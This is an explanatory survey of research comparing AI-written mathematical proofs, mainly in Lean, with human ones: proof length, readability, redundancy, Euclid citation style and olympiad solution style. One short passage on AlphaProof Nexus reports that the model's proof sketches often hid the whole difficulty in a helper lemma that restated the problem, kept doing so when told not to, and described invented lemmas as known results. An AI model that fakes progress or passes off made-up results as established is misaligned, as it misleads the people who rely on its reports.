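A year later, several companies released quite different Lean proofs, for problems from the 2025 olympiad. Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, shared the proofs by Aristotle, a prover from the American company Harmonic. Justin Asher, a forum user, counted 96,000 characters in its solution to Problem 1 and 98,000 in its solution to Problem 5. The longest human olympiad solution he found in Lean had 47,000. The solution to Problem 1 by Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs to 4,357 lines. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, calculate that it has 16 times as many characters as the same system's proof in ordinary language.

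Comparing the length of these proofs with that of human Lean proofs is not entirely fair. Myers, who wrote the two longest human solutions in mathlib's archive, explained in Meiburg's thread that reviewers had helped to shorten them. He had also moved generally useful results into mathlib, so they no longer counted towards the length of his solutions. A prover's own proof must include proofs of any results it needs that are missing from the library. Some problems also take more Lean code than others, whoever writes it.

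Much of the length comes from intermediate claims introduced with `have`. Asher thought that provers in general overused them, partly to get frequent feedback from Lean and partly to imitate proofs in ordinary language, though he saw few unnecessary claims in Aristotle's proofs. Myers, however, found the long proofs "a lot more readable" than AlphaProof's, because each claim shows what the next few lines are for. In good mathlib style, the claims would be separate lemmas with short proofs, so that a reader could follow the argument from the lemmas it cites.

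Individual lines can still be unreadable. One line that Asher quoted repeats a long expression six times, changing only the ending, to establish simple facts about three divisors. A person would probably prove the repeated part once as a lemma.

Aristotle's proofs of Problems 3 and 4 also used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code. Lean's kernel does not check the calculation, so the proof relies on the much larger compiler being correct. Most of the calculations were trivial. One confirmed that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times, and another that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. Morrison reviewed them by hand and found them correct. Myers argued that a proof that needs such a review counts as an informal solution, even if it is written in Lean. Harmonic's chief executive replied that the company could switch the tactic off with little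 loss of performance.

### Proof sketches in AlphaProof's successor

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plans the proof. Gemini writes a sketch in Lean and marks the missing parts with the placeholder `sorry`. It can pass those parts to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Gemini then revises the sketch.

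One of its results answers a question that Erdős and others posed in 1996. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, for every large enough *N*. They do not, and the reason involves powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4.

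For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest in *B* below 256 is 85. Sums of these smaller numbers reach only 206, while any sum that uses a larger number is at least 243. Every number from 207 to 242 is therefore missing. The full proof repeatedly uses close powers like these to thin out the sums.

In the published record of the attempt, AlphaProof proved three of the four supporting lemmas but failed on the main one. Gemini wrote in its notes that this lemma was "too monolithic" and added two smaller ones. One is that suitable powers of 3 and 4 come close to each other, and the other is that the sums leave gaps at those sizes. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained. The lemmas have descriptive names such as `gap_at_aligned_scale`, so a reader can follow the outline without understanding every tactic.

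Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of those nine Erdős problems. A basic version of Nexus, in which Gemini only wrote Lean code and read the error messages, solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. The breakdown into lemmas, which does most to make these proofs readable, therefore comes from a general language model rather than AlphaProof's search.

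In the full system, a cheaper model compares unfinished sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system tends to build on the ones that rank highly. The basic version had no such ranking, so rewarding clarity was not necessary for finding the proofs.

A well-organised sketch can contain no progress. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed attempts, they often found the whole difficulty in one helper lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words. The model still did this when told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as known results.

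### Short proofs that people can read

Lean proofs can be short and readable if each step has one recognisable purpose. In the talk *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) compared AI-generated Lean proofs from recent papers with versions she had cleaned up or rewritten by hand. Much of the AI-generated text was irrelevant. The models spelled out steps that `linarith`, which proves linear inequalities, or `simp`, which simplifies expressions, could have handled alone.

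Her rewritten proofs have few steps, and each calls a standard algorithm with a precise scope. In Problem 6 of the 1983 olympiad, *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle, and the task is to prove that

```
a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0
```

Macbeth's proof starts from this expression:

```
  (a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)²
+ (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)²
+ (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²
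```

Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so every factor that is not a square is positive and the whole expression is at least zero. Multiplying it out gives twice the left-hand side of the inequality. Lean does the multiplication, and a reader can see why the result holds. Finding the expression is difficult, so Macbeth calls this style hard to write but easy to read. AlphaProof's two-tactic proof is similar in form, but `nlinarith` has to find the decisive combination, which doesn't appear in the proof.

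Casework can also be clear. A 1987 AIME problem concerns integers *x* and *y* with *y*² + 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517. Macbeth's version observes that *y*² is at most 517, so *y* lies between −22 and 22, and has Lean check the 45 cases. On paper, one would more likely rewrite the equation as (3*x*² + 1)(*y*² − 10) = 507 and look at the factors of 507. Macbeth, an expert aiming for readability, chose the exhaustive check because the bound makes it obvious that the cases cover everything.

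Macbeth had seen few AI-generated proofs in this style. She suggested that the models had few examples to learn from because people rarely write this way, and that some of the tactics the style relies on were still fairly new.

### Shortening proofs automatically

Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten other systems' proofs, using 145,000 Lean proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover. They used two training methods, neither of which needed human examples of good style. In the first, the model proposed four shorter versions of each proof, Lean checked them, and the model trained on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. In the second, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each valid version equal to the fraction of the proof it removed. Cutting a proof from 1,000 tokens to 600 gave a reward of 0.4, and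 a version that Lean rejected gave none.

The full procedure first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then writes many shorter versions, keeps the shortest that Lean accepts, and starts again from that one. The main tests used eight rounds, with 64 attempts per proof in each of the first six and 1,024 in the last two. For the olympiad proofs, Gu and colleagues allowed about ten times as many attempts.

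| Original proofs | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 proofs from miniF2F (mostly school competitions) | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| 75 proofs from PutnamBench (university competition) | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| Seed-Prover's proofs of four 2025 olympiad problems | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49.9% |

Longer proofs were harder to shorten. Seed-Prover's solution to Problem 1 fell from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, which is still far too long for most people to read. A reward for correctness alone had evidently left much removable text in these proofs, as it does in chains of thought. Repairing shortened proofs that Lean had rejected worked poorly, because most of Goedel-Prover-V2's repaired versions were longer than the originals.

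Some of the shorter proofs are clearly easier to understand. One Putnam problem asks for a proof that 22/7 − π equals the integral of *x*⁴(1 − *x*)⁴/(1 + *x*²) from 0 to 1. The procedure cut the proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. What is left consists mainly of the one identity that matters:

```
x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) = x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²)
```

Each term on the right is easy to integrate. The polynomial contributes 22/7 and the last term contributes −π. Here the cuts removed repetition, and the idea is still easy to see.

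In other cases the shorter proof explains less. Lean usually checked the shortened proofs faster, and 50 of the 75 Putnam proofs sped up by more than 10%. But Gu and colleagues found that some became much slower to check, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a shorter command such as `interval_cases`, which tries every value in a range. Counting tokens favours brute force whenever a single command can run it. Using Lean's own count of computing effort instead of length removed these slow proofs on miniF2F. That measure doesn't track understanding either, since a person may find a slower proof easier to follow. The experiments measured length, speed and value as training data, but did not test which version readers understood better.

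In a 2024 forum discussion of AlphaProof, Jason Rute expected language models to be good at cleaning up correct proofs, since that is mostly a matter of style. Jason Gross countered that some improvements are not stylistic. He imagined a proof of Fermat's last theorem for numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ that checks every case. Shortening it to the length of the real proof would be about as hard as proving the theorem.

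## Measured differences in structure between machine and human proofs

Gu and colleagues shortened only machine proofs, so their results don't show whether a program could remove less from human proofs. Two studies from late 2026 compare machine and human proofs directly. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the proof terms of tens of thousands of Lean theorems from an OpenAI library and from human projects. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove Euclid's propositions again in ordinary language and compared the earlier results that each proof cites. Both studies report a clear difference between machine and human proofs, but part of it depends on which human proofs they chose for comparison.

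### What an intermediate claim costs

Proof theorists call an intermediate claim a *cut*. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed how to rewrite any proof in standard logic without cuts. His method replaces each reference to a claim with the claim's own proof. If the proof uses the claim three times, this makes three copies, and if it never uses the claim, the claim disappears.

Aryal uses this rewriting to judge whether a claim makes a proof shorter. The size of a proof is the number of steps in its proof term. Suppose a claim has a proof of size *p* and the rest of the argument uses it *u* times. Without the claim, those *u* copies take *u*·*p* steps. With the claim, its proof appears once, each use takes one step to refer to it, and introducing the name takes one more, which makes *p* + *u* + 1. The claim therefore saves space only when *u*·*p* is greater than *p* + *u* + 1, or

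```
(u − 1)·p > u + 1
```

For a claim with a proof of 50 steps, the sizes are:

| Uses | Steps with the claim | Steps without it | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 2 steps longer |
| 2 | 53 | 100 | 47 steps shorter |
| 3 | 54 | 150 | 96 steps shorter |

A claim used once never saves space, however long its proof is, because the left side of the inequality is zero. A claim used twice saves space if its proof has at least four steps.

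For each proof, Aryal calculates the size as written, the size with no claims, and the size of the *best selection*, which keeps only those of the author's claims that save space. Three measures follow, all in bits, where one bit is a factor of two:

```
compression      κ = log₂(size with no claims / size as written)
compressibility  χ = log₂(size with no claims / size of best selection)
redundancy       ρ = log₂(size as written / size of best selection)
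```

Compression is therefore compressibility minus redundancy. For example, a proof might have 100 steps of its own and two 50-step claims, one used three times and the other once. It has 100 + 54 + 52 = 206 steps as written, 300 with no claims, and 204 with the best selection of claims. Its compressibility is 0.556 bits, its redundancy 0.014 and its compression 0.542. If it had only the single-use claim, it would have 152 steps as written and 150 without the claim, so its compression would be negative.

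A redundant claim in this sense is not necessarily bad. A Lean version of the factoring proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* would probably state that the product is even and that it is a multiple of 3, then use each claim once, so both would count as redundant. The check of six remainders with `decide` states no claims, so its redundancy is zero. The factoring proof therefore scores worse than the casework, even though its idea can be reused.

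Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that human mathematics differs from the mass of all valid deductions in how well nested definitions, lemmas and theorems compress it. In mathlib, they found that an entry's length grows exponentially with the number of layers of definitions beneath it when every reference is written out, while its length as written stays about the same. Most of that compression comes from separate definitions and theorems, whereas Aryal's main measures cover only claims inside a single proof.

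### Claims that save no space

OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics contains 524 projects. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96, with about 36,000 theorems. The study also includes three smaller AI-written collections: a sphere-packing proof by Math Inc.'s Gauss system, AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, and Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 olympiad.

The human proofs come from mathlib and from what Aryal calls human research code. The research code comes from two projects, one on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and one on turning a sphere inside out. Like OpenAI's projects, each aims at a particular result. Aryal compiled everything against the same version of mathlib and measured proofs of at least ten steps.

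| | mathlib | Human research code | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 | 29 |
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% | 69% |
| Claims used more than once | 25% | 22% | 16% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Average compressibility (bits) | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
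| Average redundancy (bits) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.188 | 0.174 | 0.159 |
| Share of proofs that claims make larger | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% | 55% |

The last row is Aryal's clearest result. In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. The average redundancy of a random OpenAI project is higher than that of a random mathlib project 95% of the time, and higher than that of a random piece of human research code 85% of the time.

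The table also suggests that the difference comes mainly from how often proofs contain claims. OpenAI's proofs contain them nearly three times as often as mathlib's. Among proofs that contain a claim, the share that are larger with their claims than without them is about 85% for OpenAI (40 out of 47), 79% for human research code and 76% for mathlib. So when people state a claim inside a proof, they too usually use it only once.

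OpenAI's proofs have an average redundancy of 0.071 bits, which means they are typically only about 5% larger than they would be with the best selection of claims. The figure is about 1% for mathlib and 14% for the sphere-packing proofs. Gu and colleagues often cut machine-written proofs by half, though they counted tokens of Lean code instead of steps in the proof term. Most of what they removed was therefore probably longer arguments that their model replaced with shorter ones, rather than overhead from naming claims.

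### Repetition that the author never named

A proof may also repeat a piece of reasoning that its author never turned into a claim. To find such cases, Aryal writes out each proof with no claims and searches the result for identical pieces. A program then names every piece that occurs often enough for naming it to shorten the proof. The *realised share* is the compression achieved by the author's own useful claims, divided by the compression achieved by the program.

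Suppose a proof takes 400 steps written out in full. The author's useful claims reduce it to 300 steps, and naming every repeated piece would reduce it to 200. The author has achieved log₂(400/300) = 0.42 bits out of a possible log₂(400/200) = 1 bit, a realised share of 42%. For a whole collection, Aryal adds up the bits over all proofs before dividing. The program does not always find the best set of names, so all the true shares may be somewhat lower.

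| | Realised share, all proofs | Realised share, proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research code | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison. When a proof calls an automated tactic such as `omega`, which settles statements of integer arithmetic, the tactic writes a full derivation of its answer into the proof term. These derivations, called *certificates*, are very repetitive, and an author cannot name a piece inside one. OpenAI's proofs call automation in 21% of cases and mathlib's in 4%, so the first column's figure for OpenAI's model includes a lot of repetition that Lean's own tactics produced.

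A gap of 55% to 86% remains. Human research code is statistically indistinguishable from mathlib on this measure, so polishing by mathlib's reviewers probably doesn't explain the gap. Proof length probably doesn't explain it either, because when Aryal grouped all the proofs by their size with no claims, mathlib had the higher realised share in every group from 30 steps upwards.

But individual projects vary widely. On proofs without automation, a random OpenAI project has a higher realised share than a random mathlib project 36% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The surplus of redundant claims separates the two libraries much more reliably, at 94% on the same proofs. The possible reductions in length are again small. Naming every repeated piece would shorten the average OpenAI proof by about 8% from its fully written-out form, and the average mathlib proof by about 3%.

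People also leave repetition in their proofs, most of all in calculations. One mathlib proof, which shows that the Cartan matrix of E₈ has determinant 1, takes 561,653 steps with no claims, and the claims its author included don't shorten it. A tactic wrote the same small derivations over and over, and naming the repeated pieces would reduce the proof to 21,052 steps.

The search recognises only identical pieces, which is a serious limitation. Suppose a proof shows that *p* divides *a*², then *b*², then *c*², with the same argument each time. A mathematician would prove once that if *p* divides *x* it divides *x*², and apply this to all three. The search finds no repetition because the three passages use different letters. Aryal acknowledges that most mathematicians' lemmas are general statements like this one, and that measuring them on this scale is an open problem. The realised share therefore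 measures how well an author avoids exact repetition, but is weak evidence of how well the author generalises.

Aryal did try a measure closer to this, treating each project's separate lemmas as claims and writing out their proofs wherever the project cites them. This made the median mathlib project about 2.1 times as large and the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as large. In the first 67 OpenAI projects, proofs seemed to be compressed more at this level than in mathlib, but with 94 projects the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither sample showed any sign that OpenAI's model uses separate lemmas less than people do.

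### Automation, purpose and polish

Some of the other differences between OpenAI's library and mathlib turned out not to be specific to machines.

| Median over projects | mathlib | Human research code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Unused hypotheses | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Unused claims | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |

OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's but not longer than those in human research code. Aryal attributes the extra length mostly to automation. Leaving out proofs that use automation reduces the chance that a random OpenAI project has longer proofs than a random mathlib one from 87% to 73%, so some of the difference remains. Human research code has as many unused hypotheses and unused claims as OpenAI's library, which suggests that these are habits of anyone working towards one particular theorem.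 The number of claims is the only measure on which OpenAI's library clearly differs from both mathlib and human research code.

Aryal also compared the mix of steps in each library, ignoring names and most of the mathematical content. A random sample of mathlib differs somewhat from the rest of the library, so Aryal used that difference as a baseline. The gap between OpenAI's mix and mathlib's was 5.8 times the baseline for samples of the same size, and the gap for human research code was 1.8 times its own baseline. When Aryal counted each automated calculation as a single step, the ratio fell to 3.7 for OpenAI's library and 1.1 for human research code. By this measure, human research code looked like an ordinary part of mathlib once automation was set aside, but OpenAI's library still differed. Some of the remaining difference may come from the subject matter. When Aryal removed all automation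 and rewriting, the most distinctive feature of OpenAI's proofs was long chains of lemmas about inequalities, which some areas of mathematics need more than others.

Aryal controlled for subject only in a separate test on the Lean source code. A simple language model trained on mathlib predicted OpenAI's code less well than mathlib's in all 17 areas that both libraries cover. However, about three quarters of the overall gap came from the names of lemmas and variables, so the test mostly measured differences in naming.

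Differences between Lean versions also complicate the comparison. Aryal had to compile all the collections against one version of mathlib, and older proofs often broke. The olympiad collection lost 67% of its theorems, sphere packing 20% and Putnam 11%, compared with under 5% for the human project on Carleson's theorem. Longer proofs break more easily, so the surviving machine proofs are probably shorter on average than the full set. The 29 olympiad proofs in the table therefore deserve little weight.

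The editing of mathlib proofs is harder to allow for. Mathlib's reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, and a claim used only once is easy to remove. Most machine-written code has not been through a similar review. Anthropic says that its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long and mostly machine-written, is not yet in a form that mathlib would accept. Comparing each proof with its own claim-free form shows whether a claim saves space, but not whether the author would have removed it if a reviewer had asked. The human research code partly controls for this editing, but it covers only 11 projects from two teams.

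*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) provides a larger control, comparing four other AI-generated libraries with mathlib and two other human ones. The AI-generated libraries had between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, and the human ones between 0.21 and 0.64. But mathlib's community also keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review. It has 0.89 claims per theorem, which is higher than in one AI-generated library and the same as in another. Much of the difference may therefore reflect whether the author is building a library for others or just proving a theorem.

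Purpose does not explain every difference Asher and Pellegrino found. In the AI-generated libraries, 14% to 37% of definitions and theorems are private, so no other file can use them, compared with at most about 4% in the human libraries and 3.3% in the archive of one-off proofs. In Atlas, an AI-generated library from Meta, 61% of the text belongs to results that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in mathlib. This measures the reuse of ideas more directly than a count of claims does. However, Asher and Pellegrino chose their measures from several dozen because they best illustrated the differences, so the full set would show more overlap.

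None of these studies tested the proofs on readers. Myers found Aristotle's long proofs easier to read because of their frequent claims, so a claim may well be worth including even if it adds two steps to the proof term.

The measurements are probably sound. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of Aryal's analysis code, so Aryal checked the results against theorems about cuts that they had to obey. One of these tests at first failed on more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to. The failures exposed two errors in the code, and after further corrections every proof passed.

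### Euclid's propositions proved again

Li and colleagues avoid comparing proofs of different theorems by using the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Its 465 propositions build on 132 definitions, five postulates and five "common notions", such as the principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Each proof can use only these foundations and earlier propositions. For the human proofs, they used Thomas Heath's English translation and a published list of the results that each of its proofs cites.

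Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The models worked on each proposition separately, without access to Heath's proof or their other attempts. They had to write a step-by-step proof and list every result the proof used.

To compare two such lists, Li and colleagues calculated their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

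```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

If one proof cites Propositions 4, 8 and 26 and another cites 4, 8, 16 and 23, they share two of the five distinct propositions cited, so their similarity is 0.4. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The average similarity was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between a run of Opus and Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to foundations, compared with 13% of Heath's. When Opus cited an earlier proposition, it also tended to cite one from further back in the book than Heath did. Li and colleagues conclude that AI has its own style of proof, which they call "building from the ground up" because it tends to argue from basic facts instead of citing the more developed results that follow from them.

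One example is Proposition 5.18 of Euclid's *Elements*, which says, in modern notation, that if *a* : *b* = *c* : *d*, then (*a* + *b*) : *b* = (*c* + *d*) : *d*. Heath's proof assumes that this is false and derives a contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of them and works from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. By that definition, *a* : *b* = *c* : *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, comparing *ma* with *nb* gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing *mc* with *nd*.

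A direct proof from the definition compares *m*(*a* + *b*) with *nb*, and *m*(*c* + *d*) with *nd*. If *n* is greater than *m*, subtracting *mb* from the first pair leaves *ma* and (*n* − *m*)*b*, and subtracting *md* from the second leaves *mc* and (*n* − *m*)*d*. The two comparisons then give the same result because *a* : *b* = *c* : *d*. If *n* is not greater than *m*, they agree again, because *m*(*a* + *b*) is greater than *nb* and *m*(*c* + *d*) is greater than *nd*. Arguing from foundations gives a short proof here that shows why the result is true, although Li and colleagues suggest that it may make AI proofs wordy and hard to follow.

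### Whether the models share a style

The comparison of 0.68 with 0.37 is weaker evidence for an AI style than it looks, because the higher figure comes from three runs of one model. A person who proved the same proposition three times would probably also cite much the same results each time. Evidence of a style common to AI would have to show that proofs by different models resemble each other more than they resemble human proofs, and that human proofs resemble each other more than they resemble the models' proofs.

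Li and colleagues report that proofs by different AI models were more alike overall than AI and human proofs were, but they give the similarity figures only in a supplement. The main paper gives other comparisons between the models. An AI judge sorted every proof by whether it cited exactly what Heath cited, followed the same route in more or less detail, or took a different route. The figures for Opus are averages over its three runs, after it had redone 26 faulty proofs.

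| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same citations as Heath | – | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Same route, different detail | – | 68% | 87% | 63% |
| Different route | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |
| Total citations | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Citations to foundations | 13.2% | about 40% | 40.4% | 47.5% |
| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |

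All the models cited foundations far more often than Heath did, but their proofs differed greatly in route and length. Fable followed Heath's route for 93% of the propositions, and GPT-6 Astra took a different route almost five times as often as Fable did. Fable's proofs were on average nearly twice as long as GPT-6 Astra's.

Li and colleagues also report that the newer models' proofs fell into the same category as all three Opus runs for about 57% of propositions. Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because all three Opus runs fell into the "same route, different detail" category for 241 of the 465 propositions. A model whose proofs always fell into that category would match them on 52%.

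There is no evidence on the second point because the study has only one human author. Other human lists of citations may already exist, since Stephen Wolfram's essay *The Empirical Metamathematics of Euclid and Beyond* describes an edition from the 1800s that prints references to the theorems each proof uses. If two human editions had a similarity of only 0.4, the 0.37 between Opus and Heath would look ordinary.

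The instructions also make the lists hard to compare. The models had to record everything they used, while Heath leaves many postulates and common notions unstated. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024) points out that Euclid's own arguments also rely on diagrams and leave gaps in the text. Suppose Heath cites three propositions, and a model gives the same argument but also lists three common notions that Heath takes for granted. The similarity is then only 3/6, or 0.5.

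This effect is large enough to account for much of the gap. Opus cites 7.7 results per proposition on average, and Heath cites 4.1. Even if Opus always cited every result that Heath cites, its extra citations would limit the similarity to roughly 4.1/7.7, or 0.53. For Fable and GPT-6, which cite more than ten results per proposition, the limit is below 0.4. Two runs of Opus produce lists of similar length, so their similarity is not limited in this way.

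The share of citations to foundations is misleading for the same reason. Heath's 1,889 citations include about 1,640 to earlier propositions, while Opus's 3,575 include about 2,100. Opus cites propositions more often than Heath does, and foundations nearly six times as often. This looks more like a habit of spelling everything out, or an instruction to do so, than a preference for foundations over developed results.

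The best evidence for a real difference in approach is the 27% of Opus's proofs that took a different route, since extra detail alone should not put a proof in that category. Two of the study's authors checked 18 of these proofs and agreed with the AI judge on all of them, although they considered four borderline. On average, Heath's citations depend, directly or through other results, on 47% of the results that only Opus cited in these proofs. This fits the idea that Opus rebuilds what Heath cites, but some overlap would occur by chance because early definitions and theorems underlie so much of the *Elements*.

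Opus took a different route more often on harder propositions, in 10% of its proofs where Heath's proof was shortest and 69% where it was longest. A similar pattern appears in *SeVerus* (2026), a set of tasks in which AI agents prove that programs are correct after lemmas have been deleted from the human proof. The more lemmas were missing, the less the agents' solutions resembled the original. A long proof has more places to choose differently, so two people would probably also diverge more on long proofs.

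Li and colleagues tested whether the prompt could explain the results by rerunning GPT-6 Astra under four sets of instructions. Telling it to prefer developed propositions had almost no effect. Giving it a separate table of theorem statements from earlier books made its citations slightly more like Heath's, but foundations still made up 42% to 48% of them. The tendency to cite foundations is therefore not easy to remove by prompting. A more direct test would be to ask the models to cite only what Heath's readers would expect to see, or to add the unstated steps to Heath's list.

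The models may also have memorized the *Elements* in training, since the text is famous and widely available. A model could then draw on Heath's proof even when it is hidden from the prompt. Memorization would probably make AI proofs more like Heath's, so the true difference in style could be larger than the study found. It would also make the models' proofs more like each other, because they would draw on the same text. Fable's close agreement with Heath's routes could come from memorization.

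To separate reasoning from memory, Lixing Li of Oxford renamed everything in the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from a few axioms, so that models could not recognise familiar facts. All the models he tested took longer on the renamed version. Disguising Euclid's geometry in this way would be harder, because a model might recognise it under any name, but the test could show whether models still go back to the definitions when they can't recall his proofs.

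## Olympiad solutions by models compared with human solutions

The Euclid study compared the models with only one human author. Competition problems allow comparison with more people, because contestants and coaches post their own solutions online, often several to a problem. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, used such problems to build ProofRank, a test of how models write their correct solutions. It has 382 problems at the level of high-school competitions, each with a short final answer to make grading easier, but the models also had to justify the answer in full. Petrov and colleagues ran 13 models, none of them from Anthropic, and judged only the written solutions, not the chains of thought.

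### Five measures of a correct solution

*Conciseness* measures padding, not length. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, shortens each solution as far as it can without changing the argument. The score is the ratio

```
C = words in the original / words in the shortened version
```

Take three solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Words | Words after shortening | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 200 | 3.0 |
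| B | 450 | 300 | 1.5 |
| D | 900 | 600 | 1.5 |

B counts as more concise than A. B and D tie, although D is twice as long, because the same proportion of each is padding. Proportions within 10% of each other also count as a tie.

The other four measures are:

- *Computational ease*: how well a solution avoids heavy algebra, enumeration and checking of cases. GPT-OSS-120B reads two solutions and picks the better one.
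- *Cognitive simplicity*: how easy the argument is to follow, given the techniques it uses and the connections a reader has to make. The same model judges this, also in pairs.
- *Diversity*: how many different methods a model uses when it solves a problem four times. The score is the entropy of the methods, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of solutions that use each one. Four solutions by one method score 0, and a split of three to one scores 0.56.
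- *Adaptivity*: how often a model produces a correct solution by a method that the user names. Petrov and colleagues took 445 such requests from human solutions.

They regard adaptivity as the only quality with a better and a worse end. An expert may want the shortest possible argument, while a student may need the steps it leaves out.

Some problems can't be solved without calculation, so an absolute score for computational ease would mostly reflect the problem. ProofRank therefore compares two models on the same problem and turns the wins and losses into ratings, much as chess does. Leaving out a correction for the judge's habit of favouring whichever solution it reads first, the chance that model *a* beats model *b* is

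```
P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rating of a − rating of b)/400))
```

A lead of 400 points means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 1,800 means winning 99%.

Two models are compared on a problem only if both solved it, because wrong solutions often look good. When Petrov and colleagues dropped this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, fell 376 points on computational ease, and Step-3.5-Flash, which solved only 34% of the problems, rose 326. Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions tended to be short, high-level arguments that skipped the hard part.

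### Padding and calculation

The table shows seven of the 13 models. A solution counts towards accuracy only if it reaches the right answer and leaves out no important step.

| Model | Accuracy | Average C | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1609 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1566 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1636 | 1306 |
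| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 2.90 | 852 | 1096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 1027 | 1169 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 2.78 | 829 | 1182 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1414 | 1215 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions are on average 3.5 times as long as they need to be. It restates the goal, explains every step and repeats the result before giving the answer. On an AIME problem about an 11-sided polygon, it used 987 words for the same calculation that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did in 491, and it included an explanation that one may divide by a length because lengths are positive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most concise of the 13 models, could still lose about 30% of its words. Petrov and colleagues give no such ratio for human solutions, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models pad more than people do.

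Accuracy correlates only weakly, between 0.2 and 0.4, with every measure of style except adaptivity, and with 13 models, correlations that small could easily be due to chance. Still, the three most accurate models have the three highest ratings for computational ease. If training on correct answers simply taught models to calculate more, the most accurate ones should be near the bottom. The other models show no clear pattern. Qwen3.5 is the least accurate of the 13 but ranks fourth for computational ease, which Petrov and colleagues attribute to its tendency to look for elegant ideas in geometry. The much more accurate Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks second to last.

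Models differ far less in cognitive simplicity, where the top model of the 13 would be expected to win 65% of comparisons with the bottom one. They also all tend to stick to one approach, with average diversity between 0.17 and 0.41 for every model, below the score for a three-to-one split between approaches.

### Methods missing from the human solutions

Petrov and colleagues compared the models' solutions with human solutions collected from official sources and from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B summarised all the solutions and grouped them by technique. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions used a technique that appeared in none of the collected human solutions, and 31% of the human solutions had no match among the models' solutions.

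Many of the model solutions that matched no human solution were in number theory, where models often cite obscure results from the literature, and in geometry, where they tend to calculate with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. Of GPT-5.4's geometry solutions, 47.3% had no human match.

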